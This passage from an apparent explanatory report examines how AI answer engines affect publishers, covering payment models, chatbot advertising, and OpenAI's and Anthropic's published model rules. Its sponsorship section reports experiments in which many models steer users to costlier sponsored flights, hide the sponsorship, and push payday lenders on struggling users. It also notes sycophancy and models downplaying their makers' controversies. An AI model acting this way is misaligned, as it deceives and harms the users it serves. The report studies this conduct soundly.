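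The ruling may still help publishers on one point. ROSS lost even though its tool showed users court opinions, which nobody owns, instead of Westlaw's summaries of them. An answer engine that gives users part of an article's content could find it harder than ROSS did to claim that it does not replace the original.

### Four ways to pay

While the courts decide, AI companies are trying different ways to pay. A November 2026 guide from Prebid, an advertising-technology group, sorts them into four kinds, as Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, explains:

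| Method | Who pays, and for what | Disclosed sums | Who gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat license | An AI company pays one publisher for agreed uses over a fixed period | OpenAI to News Corp: reportedly over $250 million in five years | Publishers without a deal |
| Payment per citation or contribution | A deployer pays when a page helps to produce an answer | Google pays about 100 publishers, at rates it hasn't published | Sites outside the program, and pages that inform an answer without counting |
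| Payment per crawl | A crawler's owner pays for each page it fetches | Cloudflare's minimum is $0.001 a page | Sites whose visiting crawlers refuse to pay |
| Share of revenue | A deployer divides part of its income among publishers | Comet Plus: 80% of $5 a month | Sites outside the program, and almost everyone if few people subscribe |

A flat license gives a publisher predictable income. News Corp's deal with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year, and a site earning 2 cents a visit would need 2.5 billion visits a year to make that much. OpenAI is presumably paying for more than lost visits, including protection from a lawsuit. Because the fee is flat, News Corp bears the risk that OpenAI will use its articles far more than either side expected. News Corp is also suing another AI company through its subsidiaries Dow Jones and the *New York Post*.

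Paying publishers for each contribution to an AI answer ties payment to use, but someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. Google's pilot of such payments appears in Search Console as "AI contribution" and covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini (Schwartz, 2026, *Google tests paying publishers for using its content in AI Mode*). This is a change of position for Google, whose spokesperson ruled out sharing ad revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Publishers in the pilot say payments are uneven and hard to predict, and Google has not published the formula (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*).

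Google pays when a publisher's content contributes significantly to an answer. Britain's CMA dropped a similar test from its attribution rule because nobody could reliably identify which pages met it. Google may have found a workable measure, but publishers can't check it.

Citations are also an incomplete measure. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) cites research by AirOps, a marketing software company, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its final answers. Pachal argues that the other 85% still have value. A page may give the model background on the subject or confirm information from another page, and a page that wasn't needed for one question may be needed for the next. If Google paid only for visible links, it could reduce its bill by showing fewer of them, which would also make answers harder to check.

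Google runs a separate program, the News AI pilot, with about 400 publishers, including the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *Financial Times*. In June 2026, Google asked publishers that joined for broad rights over their content, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*. A publisher that accepts could be selling much more than the use of its articles in answers.

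### Pages crawled and visits sent

Payment per crawl is the easiest method for a publisher to check, because each charge matches a request in the publisher's own records. A publisher whose site uses Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, sets a price. A crawler that requests a page receives the price and either accepts it or leaves without the page. Cloudflare bills the crawler's owner, keeps an undisclosed share and passes the rest to the publisher.

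Cloudflare has also published counts of how many pages companies crawl for each visit they send. In June 2025, the ratio was about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. The last column shows what each company would have paid, per visit sent, at Cloudflare's minimum price:

| Company | Pages crawled per visit sent | Crawl fees per visit sent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 1.4 cents |
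| OpenAI | 1,700 | $1.70 |
| Anthropic | 73,000 | $73 |

If a visit earns 2 cents, a site would make far more by charging OpenAI's crawler the minimum price than from the visits OpenAI sends. These ratios are old, and they somewhat exaggerate the imbalance because visits from apps often don't show where they came from. They also include crawling for training, which was never likely to produce visits. Still, they help explain why chatbot companies might stop crawling a site rather than pay. Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays through this system, and a million paid fetches would bring a site only $1,000 before Cloudflare's share.

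Publishers can't safely charge Google for crawling, because blocking Googlebot also removes them from Google's search results. Payment per crawl is therefore least effective against the company whose answers take the most visits from publishers.

The number of crawls is also a poor measure of value. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's own account, points out that a crawler may fetch a page once and an engine may then cite it in thousands of answers. More than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed, so crawler operators could cut their bills sharply without using less content. Cloudflare has begun moving to payment per use. One early partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy a particular piece of premium content when they need it.

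Resellers make every method harder to enforce. Exa, which crawls the web and sells the text to AI developers, charges $1 for 1,000 full pages, which matches Cloudflare's minimum price per page. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. complained to Pachal that such companies take content for free and sell it. People Inc. says tens of thousands of different bots try to copy its pages each day, and that it blocks all but 38.

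The *Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, over this kind of resale in November 2026. They say Brave sells their articles to AI companies through its index. *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a test by the *Times*, Brave's service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one story. If the service regularly returns articles almost in full, the copyright case is much simpler than one about summaries. Brave had not yet answered in court when the suits were reported.

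### What a lost visit would cost to replace

The experiment gives a starting point for a fair price, since each overview removed an average of 0.23 visits to outside sites. If a visit earns a site 2 cents from advertising, replacing the lost income takes:

0.23 × 2 cents = 0.46 cents per search with an overview

The 2 cents is an assumption, but it is near the middle of the earlier estimate that a news page earns $9 to $31 per thousand views. At one view per visit, that range gives a price of 0.2 to 0.7 cents per overview. A participant in the experiment would have seen about 41 overviews in two weeks, or roughly 1,070 a year. At 0.46 cents each, Google would owe publishers about $4.90 a year for that person. Comet Plus pays publishers $48 a year for each subscriber, though Google would be paying for people who don't subscribe to anything.

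Dividing the money is harder than setting the total. The median overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues cited eight pages, which would give each about 0.06 cents. But Google often cites different sites from the ones that lost visits. Many cited sites don't rank on the first page of ordinary results and would probably have received few clicks without the overview. In the experiment, the first ordinary result lost the most clicks, but under payment per citation it would get nothing unless the overview cited it.

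The price also leaves out subscriptions, newsletter sign-ups and anything else a visit can lead to. Suppose one visit in 2,000 leads to a subscription worth $100. That adds 5 cents to the value of an average visit, bringing it to 7 cents, and raises the price to 0.23 × 7 cents, or about 1.6 cents per search. Agarwal and Sen add that even a licence that covered these losses would leave publishers financially dependent on Google.

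The calculation also leaves out factors that would lower the price. If overviews lead people to search more, as Google says, the additional visits should be subtracted from the loss. The price covers every lost visit, including those lost because the overview supplied a bare fact, so it may be higher than copyright law would require.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that lost traffic is the wrong basis for payment, because publishers' work also helped train the models and keeps them accurate. The objection is fair, but one site's contribution is very hard to value. If any one of five similar gardening sites left, Google would lose almost nothing, so a price based on that loss would pay each of the five almost nothing. Lost visits can at least be estimated for each site.

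### Why large publishers get the licenses

According to Brookings, the biggest deals go to publishers with national or global brands, while local papers, small specialist sites and publishers in less widely spoken languages are almost absent from the market. Negotiating a contract costs an AI company about the same whether the publisher has a million articles or fifty, so a deal with a small site is rarely worth the legal expense. A gardening site may have test results that nobody else has, but it would still need to get a reply from OpenAI before it could negotiate a licence.

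Large publishers can also make more credible threats to sue. In the United States, a publisher that registers its work in time can seek up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, without proving its losses. The *Times* lists more than 10 million registered works in its suit against Brave. A small site that never registered its articles would have to register before suing, and could then usually recover only its actual losses or the infringer's profits, which at half a cent per search would seldom cover a lawyer's fees.

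Even big publishers may find new deals harder to get. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. However, *ChatGPT reaches a fifth of Google search volume as Taboola blames AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed its first news license in November 2026. A license also does not reliably bring readers. Brookings reports that publishers with deals at first got a much higher click-through rate from AI products than publishers without them, but that rates fell for both groups and the gap had almost vanished by the end of 2025.

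Payment per crawl is easier for small sites to use because any site in Cloudflare's program can set a price without negotiating. But it doesn't give them bargaining power, because a crawler can instead read a similar site that doesn't charge.

Brookings proposes collective licensing, in which publishers bargain as a group, or a statutory license, in which a regulator sets the rates. Music offers a model, since songwriters collect royalties from radio stations they have never dealt with. Either method would do more for the gardening site than a right to negotiate alone. But songs on the radio are easy to identify, while an overview mixes facts from several pages, so a collecting body would need a way to tell whose work an answer used. A deployer might also drop the content to avoid paying. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 after Parliament passed a law to make platforms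 pay for it.

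## Advertising in chatbots and how models act when the deployer has something to sell

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and promises that they don't affect its answers. In experiments involving flights, study tools and loans, researchers gave language models a commercial reason to favor a sponsor. Most of the models did so more than half the time, often without mentioning the sponsorship. The experiments don't show whether a model would leave out a link to a useful website because its deployer earns more when people stay on the platform, which is the conflict of interest that matters most to publishers.

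### Ads in ChatGPT since February 2026

OpenAI's first test of ads in ChatGPT began on February 9 for logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription, according to the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. The ads appeared below replies with a "sponsored" label. OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the ads the user had clicked before. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and can't read conversations. OpenAI ruled out ads near health or political topics, and for users it believed to be under 18.

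OpenAI wrote that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," and it was still making that promise in October, though much else about the ads has changed. By the end of August, they ran in more than 40 countries and tens of thousands of advertisers were buying them, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Modern Retail (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could also show a row of products, which its system picks from retailers' catalogs. At launch, OpenAI stated in its help pages that no ads would appear after ChatGPT generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. In October, OpenAI announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

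OpenAI has also changed how it picks ads. In February it said it would show the most relevant ad first. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October a custom language model was interpreting whole conversations and running auctions among advertisers. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. When advertisers pay per click, OpenAI earns money if a user leaves through a sponsored link but not through a citation.

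Another new format keeps people in ChatGPT even after they click an ad. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which open a labeled conversation with a business's own chatbot, where the user can follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI describes this conversation as "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The advertiser knows what it is buying, but a publisher whose page supplied the original answer has no say in whether the user leaves ChatGPT.

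OpenAI needs its ad business to grow fast. Its goal was $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). In August, ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. Even at that rate from the first day, they would have earned only about $0.55 billion by the end of August. To reach the 2026 goal, they would then have to earn $1.95 billion in the last four months of the year, at nearly six times the August rate.

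The promise of independent answers does not cover OpenAI's own incentive to keep users on ChatGPT. If ChatGPT answers a lawn question fully and shows a herbicide ad below, the ad competes with a gardening site's review for the same sale. OpenAI gains if the person never visits the site, even if no advertiser influenced the answer.

A second promise covers some of this gap. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust before revenue, according to CMOtech US. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and people who ignore an ad may not bother to dismiss it.

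### What Google and Anthropic do about ads

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads in AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. Google also announced tests of ads in AI Mode that May. Unlike OpenAI, Google already had a huge advertising business on its results page, and it has to keep that income as answers replace links. It may be succeeding, since the randomized experiment found no measurable change in ad clicks when overviews appeared.

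Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and uses this as a selling point. It ran Super Bowl commercials that implicitly contrasted Claude with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it loses less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would, and the refusal may win it customers. The policy still benefits people who use the Claude app, because no advertiser is involved in their conversations.

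Running a chatbot without ads doesn't remove every commercial motive. A company funded by subscriptions also wants people to keep using its product. Other businesses also build assistants on Claude, and a travel site can instruct the model to favor airlines that pay commissions.

### How a commercial aim can reach the answer

A deployer can influence an answer before, during or after the model writes it. The table shows four ways to do this, with the lawn question as the example.

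| Route | Example | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's instructions | A garden shop tells its assistant to favor one brand of herbicide | The brand keeps coming up, and cheaper ones appear only on request |
| Choice and ranking of fetched pages | The system fetches pages from business partners first | Almost nothing in a single answer; another answer engine may cite different sites |
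| Interface | An ad sits below the answer, and the link to the review is small | Labels, positions and where the links lead |
| Training on engagement or satisfaction | Replies that kept people chatting earn higher scores in training | Flattery, or an offer of more help at the end of every reply |

The instructions, known as a system prompt, reach the model before the user's question, and users normally can't read them. Most experiments use system prompts because outsiders can write their own but can't retrain GPT-5.1 or rebuild ChatGPT's search.

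A biased choice of pages is probably the hardest bias to detect, since the model can summarize every page accurately and still give a slanted answer. Sellers can also influence answers through the pages a model reads, without paying the deployer. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models picked well-known brands every time. A rival could overcome this with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher, or with authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence. The marketing language had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. A deployer that profits from certain sellers could get a similar effect by choosing whose product descriptions the model reads.

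Training can change a model's answers with no advertiser involved. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The flattery was an accident, but it shows that training on user ratings can make answers more pleasing and less useful. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems downplay their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. A user could spot this by asking the same question about several companies, but couldn't tell whether training or a hidden instruction was responsible.

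An assistant can also steer a shopper through the questions it asks. If it asks about lawn size but never about price, the cheapest product is less likely to come up. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with simulated shoppers, so it can't show how real shoppers would respond.

### What models did when a sponsor was paying

The main experiment in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor those airlines but left the choice open. A user asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model saw two similar flights, of which the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and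 they picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias toward a particular airline wouldn't affect the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. Every model offered the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 100%. The models gave no false facts about either flight, but when they offered the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

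| Model | Recommends the expensive sponsored flight | Doesn't disclose the sponsorship | Suggests a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The last column comes from a test in which a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Read carefully, that instruction rules out nearly every such recommendation, so this is the most worrying result. Claude 4.5 Opus shows that a model can refuse. It also had the lowest rate of the five for the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed a sponsorship, so a model can do well on one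 measure and badly on another.

The models also treated richer users worse. They recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 49% of those who seemed poor. To find out what drove the choice, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this equation to the results:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

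Here α is the model's starting preference for the sponsor, β is how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ is how much it responds to the company's gain. An extra $700 is 10% of the wealth of a user with $7,000 but 1% for a user with $70,000, so a model with a high β protects the poorer user more. Most models had a strong starting preference and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have been influenced more by a hint to favor the sponsor than by how much the company would earn, although models that already recommended the sponsor nearly every time had little room to respond.

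Better instructions helped many models, but not reliably. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which the two recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90%. The researchers don't explain why. A deployer that adds such an instruction would therefore have to test whether it works.

### How far to trust these rates

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, less than expected from the original results, perhaps because OpenAI has updated it since. Their results supported the general finding, but the rates depend on the model and its version.

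The results also depend on scoring. Both teams used a language model to grade replies. In the replication's first attempt, the grader also saw the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the user. This put the rate of undisclosed sponsorship at 3%, while the original study suggested about 96%. The team found and fixed the mistake, which would otherwise have reversed the conclusion.

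The replication recorded the ten open models promoting a lender in 958 of 1,000 payday-loan trials, and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts are uncertain because the program counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. The team read 30 random replies and put the error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure. Even if none of them was wrong, the true error rate could be close to 10%. At that error rate, the rate of promotion would still be very high.

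These results apply more to shopping and travel assistants than to ChatGPT. In the experiments, the model that wrote the answer was told who the sponsors were. OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from answers, and if its answering model is never told who is advertising, sponsorship can't influence its answers this way. The newest models may also behave differently, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the ones in the table. The experiments used only prompts and didn't let the models fetch pages, and none tested whether a model would prolong a conversation to keep the user on the platform.

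### Whether people notice

People may miss an ad that is written into an answer. In the user study for *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants used chatbots that worked product promotions into their replies. Most began to view the ads negatively only after the questionnaire asked about products and advertising. Some had probably not noticed the ads, and others may not have minded them until asked. Twenty-two participants said the ads had reduced their trust in the chatbot.

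Some users who noticed the ads asked the chatbot to stop. GPT-3.5 had trouble complying, while GPT-4o prioritized helping the user over advertising. A deployer could change GPT-4o's behavior with a firmer instruction, so users can't rely on it.

A better defense is to ask for a comparison before a recommendation. When users in the replication first asked for a neutral table of the options, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. The request is roughly two dozen words long. It worked because the model had been given both the sponsored flight and the cheaper one. If the deployer's system had never fetched the cheaper flight, the table would have left it out too.

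Researchers can detect more than a single user can because they can collect many answers. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) suggests comparing large samples of answers statistically, since a paid recommendation may look exactly like sincere advice. One answer that names a herbicide brand doesn't prove that anyone paid for the mention, but if the brand appears in 60% of answers on one service and 20% on another, the difference needs explaining.

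### From sponsored flights to missing links

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Maier and colleagues tested whether models withhold links to useful pages, and there may be no published direct test. The nearest evidence comes from the study-tool experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a user asked for help with a math problem that the model could solve and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote paid study services. Every model tried to solve the problem every time, whereas a model that put the sponsor first might have refused and sent the user to the service. Some models also added an ad. Grok 4.1 Fast included one in 47% of replies, and GPT-5.1 never did.

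That is reassuring about withheld answers, but companies that run answer engines have the opposite incentive, which is to answer so fully that the user doesn't leave. Developers also train models to give full answers as part of being helpful, so a model could leave out a useful referral without any instruction from the deployer. A low rate of referrals therefore wouldn't by itself show that money was the reason.

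The high rate of undisclosed sponsorship is the best reason to worry, because it shows that models often leave out something users would want to know even when everything they state is correct. But in that experiment the model had a named sponsor to favor. A company's interest in keeping users on its platform is a vaguer motive, and models may respond to it less. However, users would find its effects harder to catch, since they can't spot a missing link the way they can compare two fares.

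### A test of withheld referrals

Researchers could measure this with 800 questions and a fixed set of web pages for each. For half the questions, such as the date of the next full moon, the user needs only the answer. For the other half, the best page contains something important that a summary might omit, such as the types of grass a herbicide kills. People with no other role in the study would sort the questions before any model answered them.

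Each model would answer every question three times, with the same pages but different instructions from the deployer:

- The neutral version asks for a helpful answer.
- The "stay" version adds that the company earns more when users remain in the app.
- The "visit" version adds that the company has promised to send readers to publishers.

Raters who didn't know which version they were reading would mark whether the reply pointed to the best page and explained why it was worth opening. A bare citation shouldn't count, because so few people click one. They would also mark whether the reply itself included the important fact. For the herbicide question, that gives four possible results:

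| | Reply includes the warning about grass | Reply leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Points to the review** | The user is informed, and the site may get a visit | The user can still find the warning |
| **Doesn't point to it** | The user is informed, but the site probably loses a visit | The user may kill the lawn, and the site probably loses a visit |

Suppose a model pointed to the best page for 240 of the 400 harder questions (60%) under the neutral version and for 180 (45%) under the "stay" version. With 400 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so this 15-point drop would be good evidence that the commercial motive suppressed referrals. The bottom-right cell would show how often users were hurt as well as publishers. The easy questions would show whether the model made the opposite mistake of sending people to pages they don't need, which would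 be most likely under the "visit" version.

Such a test would show how models respond to a motive, but not what the companies' real instructions contain, which only the companies know. Outside researchers could still run a partial check using ChatGPT's settings. They could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half and ask the same questions from every account. If ads don't influence answers, as OpenAI promises, the two groups should name advertised brands and recommend outside pages equally often, apart from chance. A difference would be strong evidence against that promise. Matching results would support it, but couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained the model to keep users on the platform, because both groups would be using the same model.

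## What published rules tell a model to do, tried on five questions

Judging whether a missing referral is a fault requires a standard for when a model should give one. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec, reorganized on October 29, 2026, and Anthropic in a constitution for Claude, dated January 2026. Both documents cover businesses that have something to sell, but neither seems to have a rule about when to send a reader to an outside page. The answer therefore has to come from their more general rules on instructions, honesty and harm.

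### How far a deployer's instructions go

OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them. Its own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. "Developer" is OpenAI's word for a business that builds on the model, which is usually the deployer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found this "chain of command" basically unchanged, so the previous version's examples are still a fair guide to it.

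In one example from OpenAI (2025), a store called Acme tells its assistant not to bring up other stores, and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products. A customer asks to buy a competitor's product. In the approved reply, the assistant says no and offers to describe Acme's similar products. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors.

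The Spec is stricter about OpenAI's own income. The model may not pursue "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI or any other language-model provider. When a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the approved reply is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In it, the company also promises never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

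On paper, those promises cover ChatGPT well. They give much less protection to the customers of a garden shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model and writes "keep users in the app" in the system prompt. That model would be following a developer's instruction, as the Spec generally requires, rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

Anthropic calls such a business an operator. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares an operator to an employer whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without asking why, as long as a legitimate business reason is plausible. Operators may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the users it serves. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Claude should give Anthropic's commercial interests no special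 weight in its advice.

The duty to admit a limit is the closest either document comes to a referral rule. It works when an assistant refuses a request, but less well when the assistant gives an adequate answer without mentioning a better page, because the user sees nothing that looks like a refusal.

### What the rules say about leaving things out

By default, OpenAI considers it a kind of lying for a model to deliberately withhold information that would change a user's understanding. But a developer or user can override the truthfulness and objectivity defaults with an explicit instruction. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults, which the model should not drop based on a guess about what the user wants to hear.

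"Recommend our own pages first" is explicit, so it probably overrides objectivity in how the model orders recommendations. "Keep users in the app" is vaguer and doesn't tell the model to change what it says, so treating it as permission to hide a better source would be a guess.

Under the constitution, Claude should basically never deceive anyone, including by using true statements to create a false impression. It should also share useful information by default, but an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. A shop's assistant could therefore keep quiet about a cheaper mower next door, but it could not say or imply that there isn't one.

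### Reliance on the product, and harm to publishers

The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Most people would endorse relying on a chatbot for the date of the next full moon, but a student who has stopped reading anything else might not endorse that degree of reliance. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, which leaves little room for prolonging a conversation to show more ads. The Decoder reports that Claude is also meant to treat users as "intelligent adults", so Claude shouldn't push reading on someone who wants a one-line answer.

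OpenAI's nearest equivalent is "human agency", which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. One of its new memory rules goes further and, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), says users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. OpenAI applies this standard to the use of information about the user, not to developers' commercial instructions. If it covered those too, it would rule out nearly all hidden steering.

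The rules protect publishers mainly as copyright owners, so a model could follow the rule on creators perfectly and still send them no visitors. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a library's assistant refuses to print a whole book and offers a plot summary. In another, a user asks for a paywalled news article, and the model declines to get around the paywall, then asks what information the user is looking for. Both replies respect the creator's rights and offer a substitute, but neither suggests buying the book or subscribing to the newspaper.

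Other clauses could be read broadly enough to cover lost visits. One of the Spec's five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of people a reply affects, and under the constitution, Claude should weigh harm to people outside the conversation. But the changes OpenAI announced in October concern context, oversight, agency, side effects and style, and none concerns sources. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A good difficult case would have been a referral that helps a publisher but loses the deployer a user.

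Both documents describe aims. OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic says some of its specialized models don't fully fit the constitution.

### Three views of whose interests count

**The user-only view** holds that the model should serve only the user's considered interest, which is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This can differ from what they typed. The best reason for this view is that users can't see the system prompt or the pages that the answer left out. They depend on the model somewhat as patients depend on a doctor, and few patients would accept a treatment chosen by their doctor's employer.

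The main objection is paternalism. The new Spec warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. A person who asks for one line may want only that. For referrals, the Spec suggests a fairly easy reply, which is that the model can raise a consideration and leave the decision to the user. For example, the model can add "The review also lists the grasses it kills," a single sentence that the user can ignore.

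On the house-rules view, a deployer may shape its own product as long as users know the limits. Customers don't expect an assistant in a Ford showroom to recommend a Toyota, and a business that had to advertise its competitors wouldn't offer an assistant, so users would lose whatever help it gave.

This view depends on disclosure and competition, and neither is reliable here. Lawfare writes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private, but even Anthropic's publication doesn't reveal what a travel site tells Claude to do. In the experiments on sponsored recommendations, models usually failed to mention the sponsorship. Customers can leave an obviously unhelpful assistant for a competitor, but they are unlikely to leave over a link they never knew was missing. Defenders can reply that the answer itself should disclose any limit that affects it. That works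 well when a shop limits answers to its own products, but badly for "keep users in the app", because a deployer that wrote "we left out a better page so that you would stay" would defeat its own purpose.

On the **supply view**, publishers' interests count too, because users depend on publishers for future answers. A model that answers millions of questions can affect whether a gardening site survives, even though one user's clicks can't keep it in business.

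OpenAI objects to anything like this. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Sending users on unnecessary visits would also be an inefficient way to fund publishers. If a visit takes a minute and the user values time at $15 an hour, the user loses 25 cents' worth of time to earn the publisher 2 cents. It would be much cheaper for the deployer to pay the publisher the 2 cents and spare the user the visit.

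Supporters of the supply view can reply that publishers' interests should count only when the user loses little or nothing. If two pages are equally good and one did the original reporting, the model should name that one. This weaker view is hard to fault, and it largely agrees with the user-only view because the original usually has the evidence. When the page adds nothing for the user, the supply view is a reason to pay publishers rather than link to them.

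### The five questions

The table gives what seems to be the best reply under each instruction. The last column lists the views whose holders would object to part of that reply.

| Question | No instruction about links | "Keep users in the app" | "Recommend our own pages first" | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil at 5,000 feet? | About 203°F, no link | The same | The same | Nobody |
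| How much ibuprofen can I give my two-year-old? | Ask for weight and product; point to the label and a pharmacist | The same | The same; a pharmacy's own page only if it matches the label | House-rules, if the deployer has banned outside sources |
| What did the newspaper's investigation of nursing homes find? | Main findings, with credit and a link | Findings and credit; say that the evidence is in the newspaper | Own coverage first, with a label; credit and link the original | House-rules under "keep"; supply under "own pages" |
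| Which of these two mowers does the review site prefer? | Its choice, any important condition, a link | The same, naming the review | The same choice, then the shop's page with a label | User-only, if the shop's page adds nothing |
| How do I renew my passport? | The steps and the official page | The same, including the official page | Own service with its price, and the official page | User-only, if the paid service comes first |

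**Boiling water.** The answer is a physical fact, and no publisher has a special claim to it. A cookware shop could attach its pressure-cooker page, but that would be an advertisement and would need a label. If the user mentions canning green beans, though, the model should warn that boiling water isn't hot enough to make them safe at any altitude and that a mistake can cause botulism. It should also link to a tested method for a pressure canner.

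Infants' ibuprofen drops in the United States are usually twice as concentrated as the liquid for older children, so the right number of milliliters for one bottle can be a double dose from another. Before giving a number, the model should ask for the child's weight and the concentration on the bottle. It should also mention the dosing chart on the label, and a poison center if the child has already had too much.

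A parent asking about a fever has limited explicit protection against a deployer's instructions. OpenAI's commitment to easy access to safety-critical information binds its own consumer products, and OpenAI only encourages outside developers to follow it. Anthropic's guarantee of basic safety information applies when a life is at risk, and most questions about a fever don't involve that risk. The constitution's rule against turning Claude against its users probably covers those questions, and a sensible reading of the Spec's rules on harm would too. It would be better to state this protection in both documents.

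**The investigation.** The model should say what the newspaper found. Holding back the main finding to make people click would help the publisher by treating the user badly. The link matters because the article has the evidence and the nursing homes' side of the story, which someone deciding whether to move a parent would want to read.

The user-only view allows a summary as long as the user likes, while the supply view rules out retelling the whole article even if the user asks for it. A fair compromise is to answer the user's question without reproducing the article's structure, which also reduces the copyright risk. If the deployer is a rival news site that rewrote the story, the model may follow an instruction to put the site's version first, but the reply should say who did the reporting. Supporters of the supply view would still object that the rival gets the visit for someone else's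 work.

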